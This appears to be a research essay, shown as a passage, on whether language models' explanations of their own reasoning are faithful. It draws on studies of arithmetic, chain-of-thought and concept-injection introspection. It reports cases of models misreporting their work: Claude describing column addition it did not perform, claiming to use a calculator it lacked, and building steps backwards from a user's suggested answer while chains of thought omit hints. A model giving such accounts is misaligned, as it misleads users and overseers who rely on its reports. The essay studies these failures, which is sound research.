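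Another possibility is that the reply justifies the answer rather than describing how Claude got it. When a teacher asks "How did you get that?", the pupil is often supposed to show that the answer is right, and Claude's reply does that. Sarkar points out that people's explanations of their own behaviour rarely mention low-level psychological or neurological processes either, and usually serve their purpose anyway. When an AI system writes a spreadsheet formula, for example, the user mainly needs to know what the formula does, and an explanation of how the network produced it might only confuse them.

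Sarkar calls a model's statements about its own output "exoplanations", because they look like explanations but are outside the output they describe and don't reflect how the model produced it. He thinks even the word "justification" suggests more reflection than the model is capable of. He proposes that a model should first say it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer ways to justify or evaluate its answer.

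Claude could have followed this proposal by writing "You can check this by adding the ones and carrying the 1". Instead it wrote "I added", which is a claim about what it had done. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to check the sum, but it matters to someone who wants to predict Claude's mistakes. The carry method works the same way for longer numbers, while an estimate has to become more precise relative to the sum as the numbers get longer.

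The question was also ambiguous. "Briefly, how did you get that?" can be a request for the usual working, and asking for a brief answer discourages discussion of neural networks. Lindsey and colleagues published only this wording and one reply to it. A more specific question, such as what happened inside the network, might have produced a different answer. But that answer might not have been better informed, since Claude could also have learned how people talk about neural networks from its training text.

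Finally, the reply might be true at a coarser level of description. A person who says they carried a 1 can be right even though no single neuron carries a 1. Similarly, one could say that Claude "added the ones" when it looked up 6 and 9, and that it "carried" in the sense that the extra ten from 6+9 ended up in the estimate.

This defence works fairly well for the first claim but not for the others. Every correct way of adding 36 and 59 has to account for the extra ten, even counting up from 36 one step at a time. If that is enough to make "carried the 1" true, we can no longer tell from the phrase which method Claude used. "3+5+1=9" refers to specific quantities in the tens column, which the researchers didn't find in their tracing. Even a coarse description should predict what happens when part of the process fails, and adding in columns would not predict the narrow range of answers Claude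 gave after the researchers suppressed "_6 + _9".

These readings can overlap. Claude may have taken the question as a request for the usual working and given a valid justification for the sum, while wrongly presenting it as how it had reached the answer. Confabulation seems to me the best description of that false account, but this is an inference until someone traces how the model produced the explanation.

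### How people explain their own decisions

Psychologists had a similar debate about people long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people were wrong about why they had acted or changed their minds. In one of them, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had freely chosen to do so tended to move towards the view in their essay. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. A control group remembered its earlier opinions easily.

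Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often don't observe the process they are describing, and instead use general beliefs about what causes what to name a plausible cause. In Nisbett and Wilson's view, such reports are sometimes correct because the plausible cause happens to be the real one. The parallel with Claude is close, because carrying is the most plausible way for someone to get 95 from 36 and 59. But unlike Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, who apply theories about causes, Claude may only have learned which words usually follow such a question.

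They also note that people explain some things more readily than others. Someone asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name will usually say that it just came to them. Claude solved 36+59 without writing any steps, so a person in its position might also have said that the answer just came to them. Claude's reply instead resembles the fluent explanations that people give for their social behaviour.

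Other psychologists disputed how much the evidence shows, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) summarise several of their objections in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the experiments compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups. A factor can shift a group's average without influencing everyone in it, so someone who says it didn't influence them may be right.

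Ericsson and Simon distinguished reporting what one attended to during a task from explaining why one did something, which requires further inference. They considered the first much more reliable. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in columns has "15" and "carry the 1" in mind and can report them afterwards. The corresponding question about Claude is whether anything in its forward pass plays the role of having something in mind. The features in that pass are intermediate results, but Claude can't necessarily report them.

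Šekrst and Geld also discuss choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Many people didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. But a later study by Rebouillat and colleagues found that people's reports also depended on internal evidence about their decision, and that false feedback had more influence when this evidence was weak. So a person's explanation can be partly a real report and partly a reconstruction, and the same may be true of a model's.

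One could easily run a similar experiment with Claude by changing the 95 in the conversation to 85 and asking Claude how it got that answer. If Claude explained the 85 as fluently as the 95, this would suggest that it builds its explanations from the visible text. If it objected, that wouldn't prove that it remembered its calculation, because it could have added the numbers again.

### How people explain their own sums

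Most of Nisbett and Wilson's examples concern attitudes and social behaviour, but other psychologists have tested people's reports about arithmetic directly. The case most like Claude's is an experiment by Siegler and Stern, which Siegler (2006) describes in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*. They gave German second graders problems of the form A+B−B, such as 18+5−5. A child can add the 5 and take it away again, or notice that the two 5s cancel and say 18.

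The 31 children in the main experiment did not use this shortcut in the first session. Over the following weeks, the researchers timed each answer and asked the children right afterwards how they had solved the problem. Some children answered within 4 seconds, with no sign of calculating, but said that they had added and subtracted all the numbers. The researchers considered these answers too fast for that and classified them as unconscious uses of the shortcut. Almost 90 per cent of the children used the shortcut in this way before they first reported using it.

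Children's answers sped up abruptly when they first used the shortcut unconsciously, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before to less than 3 seconds. In the group that practised most on such problems, children used the shortcut unconsciously 80 per cent of the time on the three problems just before they first reported it, compared with 9 per cent over the whole experiment.

Much like Claude, these children used one method and described another, which they had learned at school. Unlike Claude in the published exchange, they kept practising, and almost all of them eventually described the shortcut correctly.

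The children's first reports may not have been completely wrong either. Siegler and a colleague later built a computer simulation of the experiment, in which the unconscious shortcut interrupts a calculation already under way. If children do the same, "I added and subtracted" would truly describe what they started to do. The simulation also assumes that a child can describe a strategy only if the child has used it often enough or it takes long enough. This would explain why children don't report a fast new strategy at first, but the researchers built the simulation to reproduce these results, so it isn't independent evidence.

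For slower methods, children's reports seem to be fairly good. *Third graders’ verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* asked 106 Dutch children how they had solved simple multiplication problems. Their reports largely fit the patterns of speed and errors already known from other research. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* (Tschentscher and Hauk, 2015) found that adults' reported strategies predicted their performance on addition and multiplication better than objective features of the problems did, such as the size of the numbers.

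A report can predict performance without being accurate in every detail, though. Someone who says "I worked it out in steps" will probably take longer than someone who says "I just knew it", even if they are wrong about the steps. The experimental conditions also matter. In *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003) had 64 adults solve single-digit multiplication problems under instructions to be fast or to be accurate, and asked half of them to report their methods. The instructions most affected the people who were least fluent in arithmetic.

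Researchers have also looked for ways to identify people's methods without asking them. Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, examined a proposal to test how well people remember the numbers in a problem after answering it. Working through several steps was expected to weaken this memory more than recalling the answer would. But Metcalfe found that switching from calculation to a memory task distorted the results. The test also missed the effect of at least one factor known to influence people's choice of method, so an alternative to self-reports needs checking as much as the reports do.

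Even for very small sums, it isn't clear that adults know how they add. The traditional view is that they remember the answer to a sum like 3+2. *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) defends the alternative that adults count very quickly and unconsciously when both numbers are between 1 and 4. Its evidence is that when people add 1 to a number up to 4, they take about 28 milliseconds longer for each increase of 1 in that number, but their times follow no such regular pattern for larger numbers. Chen and Campbell, to whom the paper is a reply, think memory explains the data well enough.

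If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, an adult who says "I just remembered it" is wrong about how they solved one of the simplest sums. More self-reports won't settle whether they are right. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* points out that brain-imaging studies that rely on self-reports can't show whether practice replaces deliberate counting with memory or with automatic counting, since neither involves conscious steps to report.

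Response times would be little help in identifying which method Claude uses, because every forward pass goes through the same layers regardless. But researchers can inspect and change Claude's activations far more precisely than they can a person's brain activity. They found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 this way, and they could use the same approach to trace where the explanation comes from.

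## When the carry steps are written out before the answer

Claude wrote its sentence about carrying only after the 95. A model that writes the same words before its answer can use them in later forward passes. This is more useful for longer sums, such as 2647+1358. The ones add up to 15, the carried 1 takes the tens from 9 to 10, and the next carry takes the hundreds from 9 to 10. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on digits three columns away. If the model works through the columns first, it can write:

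| Column | Written step | What the model can read from it later |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7+8=15, write 5, carry 1 | last digit; carry into the tens |
| Tens | 4+5+1=10, write 0, carry 1 | tens digit; carry into the hundreds |
| Hundreds | 6+3+1=10, write 0, carry 1 | hundreds digit; carry into the thousands |
| Thousands | 2+1+1=4, write 4 | first digit |

It then reads the written digits from bottom to top and answers 4005.

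When the model reaches "4+5+", the carry from the ones is already in the text, and attention can fetch it just as it fetches the 4 and the 5. Each forward pass has to handle at most two digits and a carry, and the text stores the results between passes.

The model's answer might still not depend on the steps it has written. One could test this by changing the first "carry 1" to "carry 0" and letting the model continue. If it relies on the written steps, it will write 4+5+0=9, 6+3+0=9 and 2+1+0=3, and answer 3995. If it worked out the sum separately from these steps, it will still answer 4005.

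*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports experiments on two tasks in which replacing a written intermediate result often changed the later steps and the final answer as expected. The tokens that held intermediate results also mattered more than the rest of the text. Models did about as well with these results compressed into tokens that people can't read, so the stored values seem to matter more than the wording.

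Even when a model uses its written steps, it still works out sums like 7+8 by mental arithmetic. The steps can accurately describe the order in which the model handled the columns, but they don't explain how it added the digits in each one.

### Accuracy with and without written steps

The most detailed study of written carries is *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, by Niall Dalton of University College London. It compares three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers published the model at successive stages of its training:

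- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains the model to imitate example responses.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) then trains it to favour responses that a judge prefers.
- RLVR (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards) then rewards it for answers that a program can check and finds correct.

Dalton gave each version 384 sums, a third each with two, four and six digits. One prompt asked for only the answer and another asked the model to solve the sum step by step. The comparison covers only sums for which both responses finished within 2,048 tokens:

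| Version | Sums compared | Correct, answer only | Correct, with steps | Errors the steps fixed | Errors the steps introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | 58 | 39 |
| DPO | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | 32 | 40 |
| RLVR | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | 32 | 14 |

Only the RLVR version's gain is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that RLVR taught the model to benefit from written steps, because the SFT version might benefit just as much. On the 290 sums that both versions finished, the steps added 2.4 points for SFT and 6.2 points for RLVR. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between these gains runs from −2.1 to 9.7 points, so there may be no difference.

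The two versions were also almost equally accurate on these shared sums when they answered without steps, at 86.6 and 86.9 per cent. So the RLVR version's apparent lead in the answer-only column comes mostly from which sums it finished. Under both prompts, it finished all the two-digit sums but only 63 of the 128 six-digit ones.

Dalton also prompted the models to write the digits of the answer from right to left. This order should suit a model that adds in columns, because it can work out each carry before writing the digit that depends on it. But accuracy fell from 81.6 to 22.7 per cent for SFT and from 85.9 to 56.9 per cent for RLVR, with both kinds of prompt combined. The sums were different and the format is unusual, so this is only weak evidence against column addition.

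### Giving one version's steps to another

To separate writing good steps from using them, Dalton chose 77 sums for which all three versions had produced usable steps. Each version was then given all three sets of steps and asked for the answer. All three were more accurate with the RLVR version's steps, and they did about equally well when given the same steps. The later training therefore seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use them.

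Another experiment, on 100 shorter sums with two or four digits, compared the SFT and RLVR versions:

| Version giving the answer | No steps | SFT's steps | RLVR's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| RLVR | 98% | 91% | 95% |

Both versions did best without any steps. On ten of the sums, both could answer correctly without steps, but the steps written by the SFT version had led to a wrong answer. When Dalton gave both versions these steps, the SFT version gave the same wrong answer all ten times and the RLVR version gave it seven times.

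The written steps can therefore make the model get a problem wrong that it would otherwise have got right. This is strong evidence that the text affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the model calculates with the text. The model might only be copying the answer's digits from the working, a possibility Dalton leaves open.

### Blocking the carry statements

Dalton also tested individual statements by preventing all later tokens from attending to them. The first test kept the rest of the text fixed and measured how much the model's predictions for later tokens changed. Blocking statements that use a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", affected the DPO and RLVR versions more than the SFT version. Blocking punctuation or repetitions of the question had little effect on any version. The effects were largest on the next statement and faded quickly after that.

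The models then continued by themselves from steps that the RLVR version had begun. Blocking the statement that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random one. The likely reason is that the statement before it usually gives the carry too, as in "write 0, carry 1". Dalton therefore blocked both statements together, and compared this with blocking a random pair:

| Version | Correct, nothing blocked | Correct, random pair blocked | Correct, both carry statements blocked |
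|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| RLVR | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

The models still got more than half the sums right, perhaps because they could recompute the missing carry from the digits in the question.

The drop is large, but losing the carry may not explain all of it. Blocking the two statements also changed digits in other columns and made some responses fail to finish. Dalton's main measure was whether the digit in the affected column changed. On that measure, the carry statements clearly mattered more than a random pair for the RLVR version, but the result for SFT is uncertain. The sample is also small. Dalton reports 51 sums, but every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that the accuracy figures come from only 28.

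### Carries in the text and carries in the activations

Dalton's probes read carries less accurately partway through a model's written steps than at the end of the question, although we might expect a model that writes "carry 1" and then uses it to have the carry in its activations as well. The probes were trained to read the carry into each column while the SFT and RLVR versions worked step by step. At the end of the question, they were right 71.1 and 73.8 per cent of the time on average across layers, compared with 57.3 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written steps, they were right 57.2 and 60.8 per cent of the time.

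These figures are far below the nearly perfect scores of the carry probes that Yan trained on Llama. But Dalton trained each probe on at most 192 sums and averaged over all layers, including those where the carry may not be readable. There is also little need for a token in the middle of the working to encode the carry for every column.

Dalton then tried to change the carry, using pairs of four-digit sums that had different carries into one column and were chosen so that successfully swapping the carries should change exactly one digit of the answer. One method learned which part of the activations to exchange, and selected about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. It produced the predicted answer for 1 of 64 new pairs with SFT and 8 of 64 with RLVR. Another method copied the activations of the eight tokens before the column's calculation from one sum to the other. It did not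 produce the predicted answer for any of the 64 pairs used to test it. Pushing activations along the direction that the carry probe had found did no better than pushing them in random directions.

Probes can partly recover the carry, but nobody has shown that the model uses the information they recover. Dalton suggests that the model may spread the carry over many tokens or layers, or represent it in a form these methods can't isolate. It's also possible that the swaps were in the wrong place or that the model has no separate carry.

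The text may also have interfered with the first method. Where Dalton made these swaps, the working ended with a sentence stating the carry into the next column. Even if the swap changed the carry in the activations, the model could still get the original carry from that sentence when processing later tokens.

A single written step may involve several internal ones. For the step "6+8+1=15", Dalton used a tool that translates a model's activations into likely tokens. Just before the result, in a late layer of all three versions, the tool gave 14 a higher probability than 15. The models may have added the two digits first and the carry afterward. But this is only one example from the study, and Dalton treats the tool's output as approximate.

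The study covers one model family at one size, and mostly addition. On subtraction, the versions differed less in how much they relied on statements about borrowing. The training stages also used different data, so Dalton can't attribute the differences between versions to the training method alone. The models may have remembered some of the short sums, since 76 of 98 two-digit sums appeared in the published data from these stages, compared with one of 98 four-digit sums and no six-digit sums.

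### Real, invented and backward steps

Dalton's experiments show how the text affects the answer, but not where the text came from. Lindsey and colleagues studied its origin in three cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote steps before its answer.

In one example, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph shows that it found this by computing the square root of 64, so the written step matches the computation.

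In another case, Claude needed cos(23423), which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one, and the graph shows no sign of a calculation. Claude seems to have guessed. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. Their method is incomplete, so they can't rule out that it missed a calculation. Claude might, for example, have favoured values near 1 and −1, which are the most common for a cosine.

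The remaining case used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and it wrote 0.8 for the cosine. According to the graph, it divided the 4 from the user's message by 5 to find a cosine that would give 4. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, Claude's response moved away from 0.8.

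The researchers also varied the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Claude's steps consistently led to whatever number the user had given. On the square-root problem, Claude sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the correct answer.

Checking the written value might not have revealed the problem, because cos(23423), with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. As with 36+59, a correct number isn't evidence of how the model got it.

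This case also shows the limits of testing written steps by changing or blocking them. Claude probably used the 0.8 when it multiplied by 5, so changing it might well have changed the final answer. The step would then pass the test, even though Claude had derived it from the answer it was supposed to support. A model that already had the total of a sum could fill in the columns backwards in the same way.

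Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are artificial, and they had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why Claude attended to the user's answer.

### When the model settles on an answer

A model can work backwards from its own answer only if it has one before it starts writing. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do, using problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The models followed three worked examples in the prompt and wrote out B=5, then A=6. The researchers trained probes at every token and layer to read the values of A and B.

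In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for A was right only 17.9 per cent of the time before the model began writing, but reached 100 per cent during the steps. The pattern was similar in all nine models tested, with accuracy for A before writing between 17.8 and 26.0 per cent. The probes also mostly failed to read the value of a variable that the problem mentioned but did not require, so the models don't seem to compute every value they could.

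The models may do some of the work in advance, though. Calculating B takes only one addition, and before the steps began, the best probe could read B in 50.5 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B.

The researchers then replaced activations in Qwen2.5-7B with activations from another problem. Replacing the activations for a written step often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, especially if that step was the latest to contain the relevant value. Replacing the activations for the question had little effect.

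Kudo and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that the answer depends on the written steps, which is narrower than their conclusion that the steps faithfully reflect the computation. They kept the written text fixed, so changing the activations for the question could not change what the model wrote next. They say they did not study whether the model's state before writing determines the steps.

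They also chose problems that should need written steps, and acknowledge that simpler ones may differ. Plain addition often doesn't need written steps. Claude adds 36 and 59 in one forward pass, and Olmo-3 got nearly all of Dalton's shorter sums right without steps.

Other studies suggest that difficulty matters. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares how early the final answer can be read from a model's activations with how early a reader could predict it from the text. A large gap suggests that some of the reasoning is performative, meaning the model keeps writing steps it no longer needs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on this measure for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but only 0.012 for the harder science questions of GPQA-D.

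*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether models follow written steps that the researchers have altered. Models tended to ignore the changes on easy tasks and reach the right answer anyway, but on hard tasks they followed the written steps even when the steps were wrong.

Olmo-3 doesn't fit this pattern very well. The ten sums with misleading steps were easy for it, since both versions could answer them directly, but it usually followed the steps. This may be because Dalton supplied complete working that the SFT version had written itself, and a model may detect an inserted mistake more easily than a consistent but wrong calculation.

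An answer that can be read early may also not be final. When Dalton interrupted Olmo-3 at different points and asked for the answer immediately, accuracy was often high before the steps began, fell sharply during them, and rose again near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8 per cent of responses in any combination of versions had reached the right answer and kept it from then on. The model may still have had the answer in between, because a half-finished column could make it more likely to give an intermediate number when interrupted. But the result is a reason not to assume that all later steps are unnecessary just because a probe can already find the answer.

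### Whether a chain of thought counts as an explanation

These findings are part of a wider dispute over whether people can use a chain of thought to explain what a model did. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that it is not enough without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation, which for 2647+1358 would mean roughly the following:

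- Causal relevance: changing a written carry changes what follows.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the written columns and not from something else, such as a total that the user suggested.
- Completeness: the steps mention every important cause of the answer, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the steps are valid arithmetic.

Soundness is an odd condition for faithfulness, because an account can accurately describe a wrong calculation. Barez and colleagues also seem unsure about it. They say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but then list it among the necessary conditions.

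In some of the experiments they cite, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion in its reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and correct them without saying so. In the paper's example, a model gives the long side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct value, 13.

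Barez and colleagues think such gaps are hard to avoid, because models compute many things in parallel but write one step after another. Models may also reach the same answer in several ways. In one example, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" didn't stop a model from giving 12 as the square root of 144.

They also count Claude's account of 36+59 as a chain of thought that leaves out a shortcut. This is a poor example for their case, and much weaker evidence than the cosine example, because Claude wrote the account after answering. It shows that a model's later explanation can be wrong, but not that a model ignores or misreports the steps it writes before answering.

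The paper raises concern about how much other research relies on written reasoning. GPT-4o was used to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7 per cent treated the written reasoning as an account of the model's internal computation and depended on this for their methods or safety claims. Of the 35 papers on medicine, 14 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of this argument. They object that a chain that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false, because any readable account has to compress what happens in the network.

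Researchers asked three small models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint that pointed to a different answer. They looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. At least 80 per cent of the chains of thought in these cases didn't mention the hint, so they would count as unfaithful under the usual test. The researchers then applied other tests to these chains. One replaced the chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. Another trained the model to forget individual steps and checked whether its answer without a chain changed. For some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed one of the others.

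They also sampled many chains per question to see whether any mentioned the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains was close to 90 per cent for one model, but below 50 per cent for the other two. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, sampling more chains made little difference. These results only partly support their view, because a user normally reads one chain, and a mention in another chain doesn't make that one more complete.

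Their strongest point is that a hint can change which steps the model writes without being mentioned in them. The answer then does depend on the steps. But this is close to what happened when Claude worked backwards to 0.8. The steps led to the answer, but Claude presented a number derived from the user's suggestion as the cosine. Leaving out the suggestion made the account misleading as well as incomplete.

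The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that chains can be useful for monitoring models and may be part of the computation on hard tasks. They disagree mostly about how much an explanation may leave out. When a model writes out the carries in a sum, the columns omit how it added each pair of digits. They are still usually enough to find a mistake in the working, but not to show that the model relied on them.

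Extra text before an answer can help a model even when the text is meaningless. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models solved more problems after researchers added filler such as dots, which gives the model more computation before it answers. Some of the benefit of written carries could come from this extra computation. It can't be the whole effect in Olmo-3, since wrong steps led it to wrong answers, but Dalton didn't compare the written steps with filler of the same length.

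## Whether models can report their own internal states

Claude 3.5 Haiku would need some way of reading its earlier activity to describe its own addition correctly, except by luck. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can do this, though most of their experiments don't involve arithmetic. The researchers set an internal state themselves, so that they know what a correct report would be, and then ask the model about it.

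### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria that a self-report has to meet to count as introspection. Jack Lindsey was also the lead author of the addition study, and the criteria are easy to apply to Claude's account of its sum:

| Criterion | What it requires | Claude's account of 36+59 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | mostly fails |
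| Grounding | The description would change if the internal state were different | untested |
| Internality | The state affects the description inside the network, and not through text the model has written | untested; the visible text is enough to produce the account |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact about its own state before or while it reports it | untested |

Lindsey mentions misdescribed calculations as a failure of accuracy, presumably with this case in mind. By his definition, this failure means Claude's account is not introspection. His other criteria matter when an account is accurate. A newer model might accurately repeat the published description of the two paths and still not meet those criteria, just as a model can correctly call itself a transformer because its developers trained it to, without having inspected anything.

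The internality criterion excludes conclusions that a model draws from its own output. For example, a model might infer from its own strange answers that a user has manipulated it, but an outside reader could infer the same thing from those answers.

The last criterion, that the model has registered something about its own state, is the hardest to test. In Lindsey's example, researchers stimulate a model's neurons to make it likely to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true and depends on the internal state, but the model need not have registered anything about itself. Similarly, Claude's "ends in 5" feature makes it more likely to write 95 without representing the fact that Claude has worked out a last digit.

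### Contents, disturbances and processes

A model could report at least three kinds of things about its internal activity, and each requires different information. It could report content, meaning which concept or number is active, such as a number ending in 5. It could report a disturbance, meaning that something has changed or is out of place. It could also report a process, meaning how it got from one thing to another, for example by combining a rough estimate with a last digit.

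Claude's reply about carrying described a process, which takes more than reporting which contents were active. Even if Claude could report that "near 92" and "ends in 5" were both active, it would still have to know that the last digit came from the 6 and the 9, and that the two results together determined the answer. A model might also notice a disturbance in the middle of a sum without being able to name any of the numbers involved.

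### Injecting a concept

Concept injection puts a known content into a model's activity. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread.", recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average of such recordings for other words:

v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

What remains should be specific to bread. In a separate conversation he then added the vector to the residual stream at one layer,

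h′ = h + α · v(bread)

where α is the strength of the injection. The prompt in this conversation explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model, and that some trials are controls without an injection. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The wording is identical in both kinds of trial, so the model cannot tell them apart from the text.

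A reply counts as a success only if the model reports noticing something before it names the concept, and then names the right one. Without this rule, the vector could make a model write "bread", and the model could then infer from the odd word in its own text that someone must have injected it. The yes-or-no question also makes the task harder to pass through the vector's influence alone, because steering a model towards "bread" doesn't also steer it towards "yes".

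Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best, and Claude Opus 4 did about as well. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The model misses injections that are too weak, and its replies stop making sense when they are too strong. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

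Lindsey also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reports that a variant trained to avoid refusals claimed to detect a thought significantly more often when there was one than when there wasn't. So Haiku, which misdescribed how it does addition, may have some ability to report its internal states, though much less than the Opus models.

The success rate depended on what Lindsey injected. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. With random vectors, which stand for no particular concept, the model detected something in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength, and the words it then gave showed no pattern. When he dropped the explanation about injected thoughts and asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies looked like introspection.

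Lindsey also warns that even when a model correctly identifies an injected concept, most of its reply may be made up. He once injected a vector for text in capital letters into Opus 4.1, which said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting and that the thought was "overly intense" and stood out unnaturally. The experiment is evidence that the model detected the vector and identified its topic, but there is no evidence for the rest of the description.

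### Whether the model meant what it wrote

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question about the sum, because it concerns a word the model has apparently just written. He gave the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer himself with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident.

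He then repeated this but injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, and the model more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting the vector afterwards, during the question, did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word in the text with something it stored earlier, perhaps its prediction of what it was about to say.

This is relevant to the proposed test of changing Claude's 95 to 85 and asking how it got the answer. If Claude denied that 85 was its answer, injecting a vector for 85 before the altered answer could help show whether Claude had checked its earlier prediction or added the numbers again.

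When the model accepted "bread", it also invented explanations for why the word had come to mind, though the real cause was Lindsey's vector. The model's claim that it meant the word depended on its internal state, but its explanation of how the word got there did not have to. Similarly, in the addition case, Claude got the right number but gave a wrong account of how it did so.

### How a model detects an injection

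Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, a Google model with public weights. When they injected a concept at layer 37 of 62, the model reported detecting something in about 39 per cent of trials across 500 concepts, and it never did so in trials without an injection.

They broke the model's MLP layers into features, much as Ameisen and colleagues did for Claude. Some features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. A very large number of other features just after the injection layer, called evidence carriers, each respond to changes in a particular direction. A carrier for geological terms responds to an injected "granite", while others respond to many concepts. The carriers suppress the gates, and if they suppress them enough,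 the model no longer gives its default answer of "No".

The interventions support this account fairly well. Setting the top gates back to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model report an injected thought in up to 25.1 per cent of cases. Removing the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity, but no small group of carriers had much effect by itself.

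The model seems to name an injected concept by a largely separate route from the one it uses to detect the disturbance. When Macar and colleagues started its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", it named the concept 57.7 per cent of the time, and resetting the gates reduced this only to 46.2 per cent. Detection also worked best with injections in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the final layers.

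The ability to distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one appears during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. The published training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B show the same development. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still made more false alarms than correct detections. After direct preference optimization, false alarms nearly vanished, and the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 9.8 percentage points.

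Nobody trained OLMo or Gemma to detect injections. Macar and colleagues found that the comparison between better and worse responses was the part of preference optimization that mattered, and that preference data from any one subject area was enough to produce some of the effect. They did not find out why.

A model that answers "No" by default may also register more than it reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activity that is responsible for refusals, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They describe a similar result by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who injected a concept only during an earlier turn of the conversation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then reported the concept in 0.3 per cent of cases, but in 39.9 per cent when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection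 might work.

### A general push towards "yes"

A steering vector might make a model say "yes" more often to any question. Victor Godet tested this in Mistral-22B by asking questions such as whether 1+1=3. According to Macar and colleagues' summary, injecting the vector moved the model towards "yes" on these questions about as much as on the question about injected thoughts.

Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1, using unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. So the objection seems to hold for only some models. Godet himself later found that the Mistral model could do better than chance on a version of the task without a yes-or-no answer.

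Macar and colleagues also have an argument against the simplest form of this objection. Suppose detection depended only on how far a vector points in one "yes" direction, d. Take the difference between two concepts, A − B, and its reverse, B − A. Their projections on d are

d · (A − B) = p and d · (B − A) = −p

so at most one of them can push the model towards "yes". In fact, for 23.3 per cent of pairs drawn from the easily detected concepts, both directions made the model report an injection. The researchers also reset the 200 features that most promote "Yes", which made no meaningful difference to detection. A single push in one direction therefore can't explain the results in Gemma, although it may contribute to them.

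### Noticing that something changed without knowing what

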